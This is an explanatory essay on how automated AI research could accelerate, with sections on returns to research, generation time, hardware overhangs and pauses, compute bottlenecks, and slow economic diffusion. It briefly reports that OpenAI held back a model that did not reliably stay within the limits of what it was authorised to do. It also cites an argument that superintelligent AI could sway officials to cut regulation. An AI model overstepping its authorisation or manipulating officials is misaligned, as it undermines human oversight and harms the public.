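Greater capability alone isn't enough to keep AI research accelerating, because an AI that learns new tasks without running more efficiently only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. If a company has fifty human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of a thousand more, its research can never exceed the work of 1,050 people, however many tasks AI can do. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size produces ever slower growth. Greater efficiency alone isn't enough either, because the tasks that still require humans would eventually limit progress.

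Tadepalli states both conditions as returns. For efficiency, he asks how many times AI research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is close to the usual meaning of *r*. For capability, he asks how many times the ceiling doubles. Both answers must be above 1.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still had to do half of all research, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to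 more computing power, which he leaves out.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both conditions | – | – | 49% |

For capability, the median of the simulations is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, so the central estimate makes the case for rapid automation look stronger than the full range of inputs does. Only efficiency fell short in 37% of the simulations, only capability in 7%, and both in another 7%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

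The 49% is the share of simulations that passed, given ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not a probability. His model omits the computing power that experiments need, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only doing the same task more efficiently.

The capability estimate also depends on the assumption that long tasks are the hard ones. Choosing which of five promising ideas to pursue might take a good researcher a minute and still be among the last tasks AI could do well. If people had to keep making many such decisions, the ceiling would rise more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

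Anthropic grants that Claude may never learn to choose research directions well, but says that a conservative reading of its evidence still implies "compounding acceleration", because people would spend most of their time on the small share of work that sets directions while Claude did the rest. If that share stayed at 5% and only people could do it, research could become up to twenty times as fast. That speed-up would happen once, and compounding beyond it would require the human share to keep shrinking.

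*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models software and hardware research together. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that fast enough automation of both could in principle set off an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. Better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, so feedback loops that are too weak to set off an explosion on their own can be strong enough together.

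Burtsev finds the same for competing laboratories. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory is below the threshold on its own, but together they produce 1.1 units of new improvement for every unit in the previous round. Progress therefore amplifies itself, even though neither laboratory would see this in its own records.

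Chan's group points out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would hold back the rest, so it is still unknown whether automation is fast enough.

Cunningham's negative result and Tadepalli's near-even split are compatible because they refer to different times. Cunningham's group estimated how strongly AI has recently affected research, while people were still doing most of it. Tadepalli's conditions determine what eventually happens if recent trends in automation and efficiency continue. The loop could be too weak in 2026 and become strong enough later.

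### The length of each round

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord instead models it as a series of rounds, in which each AI system helps build a better one. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*, and shows that whether growth goes to infinity depends mainly on how quickly this time shrinks.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case. Suppose AI does the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. After each doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. This is hyperbolic growth, and computer speed would reach infinity after 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

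Ord proves that growth to infinity in finite time requires the lengths of all the rounds to have a finite sum and the gains from all the rounds to add up to more than any limit. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so only a finite number fit into any finite period. If the first condition is met, the gains can be modest, and even adding the same fixed amount every round would be enough.

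If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million after five rounds and ten trillion after six. This growth outpaces every exponential, but capability is still finite on every date. Under the corresponding continuous equation, it would reach infinity after the first three months.

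Some predictions of infinite growth therefore come from the form of the equations. In Tadepalli's model, for example, any self-sustaining acceleration eventually becomes growth to infinity, but the model doesn't divide improvement into rounds. If it did, and each round had a minimum length, his two conditions could hold and capability would still be finite at every date.

Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because every way of improving AI takes some time. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but the gains are limited unless the model itself changes. Better training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

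Suppose each round doubles capability and the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, but no round can take less than one month. On Solomonoff's pattern, which has no such minimum, capability would become infinite at month 24. With the one-month minimum, the first four doublings take 22½ months, and capability then doubles every month. At month 24 it is 32 times its starting level. A year later it is 4,096 times its month-24 level, so keeping up would still be very hard after the acceleration ended.

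Ord expects an explosion to have roughly three phases. Growth speeds up while the rounds of improvement get shorter, settles into a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could come from physics, but the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could impose one much earlier.

Burtsev's model includes a similar limit. However much research a laboratory does, an initial gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain can grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number.

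Some measures of AI progress can sensibly reach infinity. If an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its score only reaches 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves roughly this way. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the AI could still be poor at learning from few examples.

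Whether progress accelerates or becomes infinite has limited practical importance, because fast progress could cause trouble even if it did neither. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and it never sped up again, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Training runs and smoothness

Training a new model appears to be the most important slow step today. Chan and colleagues say it can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a complete training run, at most about four rounds could happen each year. This would make an explosion slower, but also less smooth.

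At today's pace, a new model every three months brings three months of progress. If research became ten times faster but training runs didn't get shorter, each new model would bring two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The first of these models would be about 2¼ years ahead of the old trend, using Grace's measure of discontinuities. Research would have to be about 41 times as fast as today to put a single release ten years ahead, the threshold AI Impacts uses for a substantial discontinuity.

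Ord warns that larger steps between models would bring some of the dangers of an abrupt takeoff, with less chance to learn from weaker systems and a wider gap between the leading company and its rivals.

Developers can shorten the steps in several ways. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and training more efficiently so that a new model reaches a given level sooner. A company in the middle of an explosion would have strong reasons to do both, since the methods used in a three-month run would be out of date before it finished. But nobody knows how much either approach can shorten the steps. Anyone predicting how continuous an explosion would look from outside would therefore need to know both the pace of research and the length of a training run.

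### Automation inside the laboratories

The most direct evidence of how much research AI already does comes from the companies that build it. They choose what to measure and publish, so outsiders can check little of this evidence.

Tadepalli reports that Anthropic has sorted its model-development work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time it takes. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. The share is also weak evidence about *r*, because AI tends to take over the easier tasks first.

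Other figures show the same trend. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI thought AI coding was worth the computing power, but not how much it sped up research.

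The fourfold gain in the calibration comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. People can misjudge such gains badly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study that found AI made experienced programmers slower.

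The evidence on research judgement is weaker still. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for its best in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, the results can't show that AI has better judgement than those researchers. They are more useful for comparing successive models.

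In another experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

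Despite this automation, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. One explanation is that work has piled up at other stages. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

Another explanation is that labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, with computing power accounting for most of the rest. If labour counts for a third of research effort, staff who really do get four times as much done raise total effort by a factor of only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4). With a λ of 0.6 to account for duplicated work, progress would then be about 1.3 times as fast.

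## Hardware as overhang and as bottleneck

AI companies spend more on computing power than on researchers, so the supply of chips could matter to takeoff as much as the supply of ideas. Some people expect AGI to arrive when there are already enough chips to run a huge number of copies, which would make takeoff abrupt. Others expect a shortage of chips to hold AI research back, however many AI researchers there are.

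Both could be right, because companies use chips for several purposes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish training new models, running experiments to find better methods, and running finished models (*inference*). A company could have more than enough hardware for inference but far too little for experiments.

### Three meanings of "overhang"

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a *hardware overhang* as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, there will probably be many. Without an overhang, the software comes first, and the earliest powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

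Other people use the term differently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its writer asked some friends what the term meant, they most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This definition isn't very useful, because with good enough methods people could train human-level AI on very little hardware. The post suggests asking instead how quickly developers could scale up their largest training runs. A commenter suggests also asking how much more intelligence better software could get from the computing power that produced the first AGI.

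Suppose a company has just trained an AGI. If its machines can run 50,000 copies, it has an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. If it could get the money and chips for a training run ten times as large next month, it has room to scale up. If better software around the model would make every copy twice as capable, the model has unused potential. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that today's models have some unused potential too. How fast AI could use that potential depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort, while spare chips and larger training runs raise new questions.

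### How many copies could run at once

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained the first AGI could run many copies as soon as training ended:

copies = training compute ÷ (training time × computing power one copy needs)

Suppose training a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The training machines then do about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one copy of the trained model needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same machines can run about 58,000 copies. If it needs 10¹⁴, they can run about 580,000. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) expects millions of copies if AGI resembles today's language models.

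The number of copies that the training hardware can run grows with the size of the model. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. Hardware that can train the larger model in the same time can therefore run about three times as many copies of it as the smaller model's hardware can run of the smaller model.

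Chan and colleagues instead used token counts to estimate the number of AI researchers, and got about 20 million for OpenAI alone. They divided ten trillion tokens a day by half a million tokens per researcher per day.

The two methods are closer than their results suggest. If 580,000 copies work at human speed around the clock, they do about 1.7 million eight-hour workdays every 24 hours. Fighter's World's *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, a second-hand summary, puts OpenAI's inference chips at about 10²⁵ operations a day, twice as many as the training machines in the example. Its figures work out at 10¹² operations per token, or 5 × 10¹⁷ for a researcher's workday. A copy that needs 10¹⁴ operations a second would use nearly six times as many in eight hours. With twice the hardware and a workday that needs about a sixth as many operations, the total rises from 1.7 million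 workdays to 20 million.

Chan's group assumed today's running costs and derived the half-million figure from attempts of up to eight hours at benchmark tasks. Such an attempt may achieve less than a good researcher does in a day. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) introduced the method in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* and stress that their millions of "digital workers" can do only a narrow set of tasks.

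The blogger caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that one Nvidia H100 chip can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already do. Fighter's World puts OpenAI's inference hardware at about 480,000 of these chips. At that rate, they could do about three million workdays of expert work a day, near the bottom of Chan's range of 2 million to 200 million.

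Even 58,000 copies would be many times the research staff of a leading AI company. But running them would use all the machines, leaving none for customers, experiments or the next training run.

### Whether an overhang makes takeoff abrupt

The argument that spare hardware leads to an abrupt takeoff is older than today's language models. Shulman and Sandberg responded to people who predicted human-level AI mainly from the falling price of hardware in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Sandberg summarised their case in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

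If software is the main obstacle to AGI, progress depends on rare insights and slow experiments, which more researchers can speed up only a little. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could match 1,000 working for ten. Meanwhile, chips keep improving past the point where they could run a human-level mind. By the time somebody finds the last insight, there is enough hardware to run many copies of the AGI, or faster or larger versions of it. Software is also quick to copy, so the result could be a sudden intelligence explosion.

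If hardware is the hard part, the first AGI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. Little will be left to run more copies, so at first the explosion can grow only as fast as the hardware supply. Sandberg concludes that an early AGI would bring a smoother takeoff than a late one, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

Heavy spending on training weakens this argument. Developers have found that larger training runs produce better models, so they buy chips now instead of waiting for the last insight. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. A company that already uses a large share of the world's suitable chips can't make its training runs a hundred times larger overnight.

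This reply is a good argument against a sudden increase in the size of training runs, but it doesn't rule out a large number of copies. Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumes that an AI which uses all the hardware its developers can afford will leave little room for a second one. That made sense if running the AI was the main expense. For a model like the one in the example, a company could spend its whole budget on training and still have the machines to run 58,000 copies, and spending more on training would let it run more.

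Whether many copies of a new model would cause a jump depends on what the hardware was doing before. If the previous model was nearly as good, thousands of copies of it were already at work, and replacing them adds little. If it couldn't do the work at all, a company with a few thousand researchers gains the equivalent of many more within a day. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a large hardware overhang as a separate route to a jump from human level to well beyond it. But unless the hardware was idle or doing something else, the overhang mostly magnifies a jump in capability that has another cause, such as the addition of a last missing component.

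### Whether a pause would store up a jump

People make a similar argument against pausing AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates it with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so once it ended developers could train much larger models than before. Progress would then skip the intermediate steps.

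This requires hardware to keep improving and accumulating during the pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagines three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, so the same money buys 64 times as much computing power. That is probably too fast, because the two existing cards behind the fourfold figure came out about two years apart. At that rate, three years would bring an eightfold gain. A pause could also reduce the money available for chips, since AI progress attracts revenue and investment. The reduction would be smaller if governments limited only the largest training runs and companies kept selling their existing models.

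Developers must also be able to use the extra hardware quickly. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year and a pause lasts two years. If developers catch up completely, the largest run grows 16-fold as soon as the pause ends. If growth resumes at the old rate, they stay two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better.

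The pause also has to end suddenly. This could happen if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government abandoned it for fear of a foreign rival. A limit that rose a little each year would release the stored-up hardware gradually, and one that nobody lifted or evaded would never release it.

Even if all this happens, a pause backfires only if the leap does more harm than the delay did good. Complete catch-up would bring AI to where it would have been without a pause. It wouldn't count as a jump by AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, which subtracts the time since the last record. People would still have lost the chance to study the systems in between. According to the post on overhang risk, opponents of a pause rely on two further claims. The growth of hardware implies neither the first, that most progress in making AI safe will come from studying models close to superhuman, nor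 the second, that the rebound will be so fast that safety research ends up further behind than it would have been without a pause.

The effect of a policy also depends on what it restricts. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tracks three overhangs, in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and finds that one can shrink only if the others grow. In its scenario where AGI comes soon, a pause in software efficiency gains can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff. AI Impacts thinks that even a limit on training compute, the policy most likely to create an overhang, might not be a problem. A policy that made chips more expensive clearly would not create an overhang.

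Heninger found no examples of such a rebound in other technologies. He later looked at the tonnage of navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy between the world wars and perhaps for the Italian one, but not for any other great power. This is weak evidence, especially as countries had other reasons to build warships in the 1930s. Each step of the argument about pauses is possible, but the argument requires all of them to hold.

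### When researchers can't replace chips

Once AI does the research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips. In the earlier example, suppose the company uses half its machines to run AI researchers that each need 10¹⁴ operations a second. There would be about 290,000 of them, sharing the other half for experiments. Each would have about 1/290 as much computing power for experiments as each of a thousand human researchers sharing that half.

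How much this would slow them down depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, or σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2% more computing power per worker. If σ is 0, they need the two in a fixed ratio, as a taxi company needs one car for every driver on a shift.

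When σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot push progress past a maximum speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit assuming that computing power is fixed and that researchers and computing power have equal weight.

| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
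|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital (σ) at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even infinitely many AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

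Forethought doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. A washing machine factory can't save capital by working on a smaller scale, but AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and think longer about which to run. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its average one.

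Forethought thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case computing power would hardly matter in the early stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and a small change in σ changes the limit greatly.

### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

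In the first version of the model, research combines labour with computing power of any kind. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is 2.58, which implies that AI researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips.

The second version is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. As models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. The estimate becomes −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

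The answers differ because the price of computing power and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. Suppose wages stay the same, computing power falls to a tenth of its price, and the largest training run becomes a thousand times as large. An experiment at the new largest scale then costs a hundred times as much as one at the old. In the data, spending shifted from wages towards computing power. If the companies wanted computing power itself, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, as expected if it can replace labour. If they wanted large experiments, they were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't replace it with labour.

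The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements.

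The first estimate is also sensitive to how it is calculated. It stays above 1 with only DeepMind's data or only the years from 2020, but falls to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated another way. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but a σ of 0.89 would put a limit on progress, though a high one.

More efficient algorithms may not relieve a hardware bottleneck. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, which Forethought counts as a strong argument against a bottleneck. But they also make the best model the company can train more capable, and if useful experiments have to keep up with that model, the company can run only as many as before. Chan and colleagues therefore see the central question as whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Researchers already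 make some predictions this way from very small models, but nobody knows how reliable they would be as models improved.

Forethought has a good reply to the second version. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Such steady progress would be surprising if those experiments were essential, though less so if some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from the growth in scale.

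### Algorithms that need scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same result.

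All the tested changes together made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a gain of 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for untested changes brought the total gain to less than 100 times.

Most of the rest seems to come from algorithms that help more at larger scales. Before 2017, many language models used an older design called the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, an early transformer would have an advantage of about 350 times. A better balance between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7, and improvements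 that work equally well at every scale add a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the better balance, account for 88% of that gain.

Measured "algorithmic progress" depends on the baseline. A company that keeps using the same transformer design in ever larger training runs will seem to be making rapid progress if someone compares its models with LSTMs, even though its algorithms haven't improved on ordinary transformers. The progress measured against LSTMs would stop if computing power stopped growing.

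An improvement that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test, so researchers with fixed hardware might never find it. This supports Whitfill and Wu's second version, though it doesn't show that every future improvement will depend on scale in this way.

The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest version of GPT-3 in 2020. The result is also sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale, and the figure still leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate. The study stops at 2023, before developers made much use of reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that past gains depended on scale, but weaker evidence of what AI researchers could discover on a fixed stock of chips.

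### Better chips and more chips

AI could also relieve a hardware shortage by helping to make chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the software loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it increases chip production.

Hardware takes longer to improve than software because a new chip design does not speed up existing chips. Suppose the world has 100 million AI chips and makes 50 million a year. If AI finds software that runs twice as fast, all 100 million chips benefit almost at once. If it designs a chip that is twice as fast and factories switch to it immediately, total computing power after a year equals that of 200 million old chips, only a third more than the 150 million there would have been without the new design. The switch itself also takes time. Chan's group notes that AI already helps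 with chip design, but that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years.

Chip production can grow without better designs. If AI and robots could build chip factories, and those factories doubled the number of chips every year, the number of AI systems would also double every year, even if no single system became more intelligent. This loop doesn't require new ideas, so it could continue after research reached diminishing returns. But it needs factories, machinery, electricity and robots that can do the physical work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lack of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit the supply of computing power.

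*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives three conditions under which hardware research alone could cause the population of AI systems to explode: more AI researchers must lead to faster hardware improvement, the improvements must not become much harder to find, and there must be plenty of room left for them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found in their 2026 model that this loop and the software loop could also reinforce each other.

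More chips wouldn't necessarily remove the bottleneck on experiments. If a company doubled its hardware and used it to double both its largest training run and its research compute, it could run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. To run more, it would have to limit the size of the models it trained, which might be hard to justify while its competitors were training larger ones.

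## From capability to deployment and economic effect

A company could have a model that does most intellectual work, and enough chips to run it, yet change very little outside the company. For the model to have a wider effect, the company has to release it, other people have to build it into useful products, and employers have to reorganise work around it. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years and those who expect it to take decades often disagree mainly about these later steps.

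### Four stages, each with its own pace

A new ability can pass through four stages:

- *Capability*: a model can do something in tests.
- *Internal use*: its developer puts it to work, for example on AI research.
- *Release*: outsiders can use it, perhaps with restrictions.
- *Economic effect*: enough people use it, for enough purposes, to change what the economy produces.

Davidson distinguishes the first stage, capabilities takeoff, from the last, impact takeoff. The stages in between matter because progress can be smooth at one and abrupt at the next. Suppose a company's best model gains one point a month on some broad index. If the company releases each version as soon as it is ready, customers see the same steady improvement. If it withholds every version for a year and then releases the latest, they see a 12-point jump, even though progress inside the company was steady.

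AI systems can improve gradually from one release to the next and still affect the economy abruptly, for example if a steadily improving AI bookkeeper becomes reliable enough to work alone and many firms adopt it in the same year. A sudden jump in capability can also have a gradual economic effect. If a discovery suddenly let AI design far better batteries, manufacturers would still need years to build the factories, so battery sales would rise slowly.

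The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divided the process differently in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in a talk with the same title. A language model is a method, a code editor that uses it is a product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, which *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the essay, describes as changes to work processes, organisations, laws and norms. This scheme has no separate stage for AI that a developer uses but doesn't sell, and much of the dispute is about that kind of use.

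### Models held back in 2026

In 2026, several companies had models that the public could not use or could use only in part. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had a "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest level on the company's safety scale. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and according to Axios, only a small group of testers was to get the model's full abilities.

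Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October public release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. If OpenAI's next public model is better than GPT-6.1 Astra, customers will get two steps of progress at once, even if development inside the company was steady. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, also with restricted access at first.

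A developer can also affect the outside world without releasing a model. According to The Next Web, on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can build on the correct results even though they can't use the model. A company could also use an unreleased model to produce chip designs or new drugs, and the number of customers for its AI would then be a poor guide to what that AI could do.

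The delays in these cases are a matter of weeks or months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades.

### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be large, like electricity's, but gradual even if capabilities keep improving fast. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they point out that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread after the underlying technology existed. Firms had to develop products, train people and reorganise their work, and governments had to adapt laws. Annual growth averaged less than 3% even during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable because the growth continued for decades. On this view, an announcement that somebody has built AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy.

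The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, became better at chess than any person in history after about three hours of training. Waymo's cars took about twenty years to develop because the company had to test them on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. If most important work resembles driving more than chess, each round of improvement has to wait until people have used the results of the last one.

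*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades because today's AI learns much less from each hour of experience, which could improve. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues that slow diffusion through the whole economy matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, have expert staff and can put a new model to work at once. So if AI speeds up AI research, hospitals and law firms that are reluctant to adopt AI will do little to slow that research.

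This is a good reply about capability, because only a few companies have to change how they work. It doesn't show that hospitals or building firms would change any faster. To address this, AI Futures Project argues that superintelligent AI could help remove the obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It also expects the boldest users to determine the speed of adoption, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor draw many of their examples from the most cautious.

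Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) rejects the further claim. Many of the limits on AI come from laws and institutions, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

This argument is more convincing for some obstacles than for others. More intelligent designers can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. But firms often adopt software slowly because nobody has time to convert old records, write instructions and train staff, and sufficiently capable AI could do most of that work. Sarma and colleagues include this possibility in the case for rapid diffusion, and list liability, regulation and organised opposition to AI among the reasons to expect slow diffusion. Nobody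 has measured how much of the usual delay comes from each kind of obstacle.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it might cause some discontinuities in AI's impact even if widespread diffusion were slower. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart shows how many people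 were curious enough to try a free product, and two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

### What firms report

The best regular figures on AI adoption come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks. On the survey's current question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, about six percentage points a year, 90% of firms would be using AI in late 2037. Adoption often speeds up before it levels off, so this extrapolation is not a forecast.

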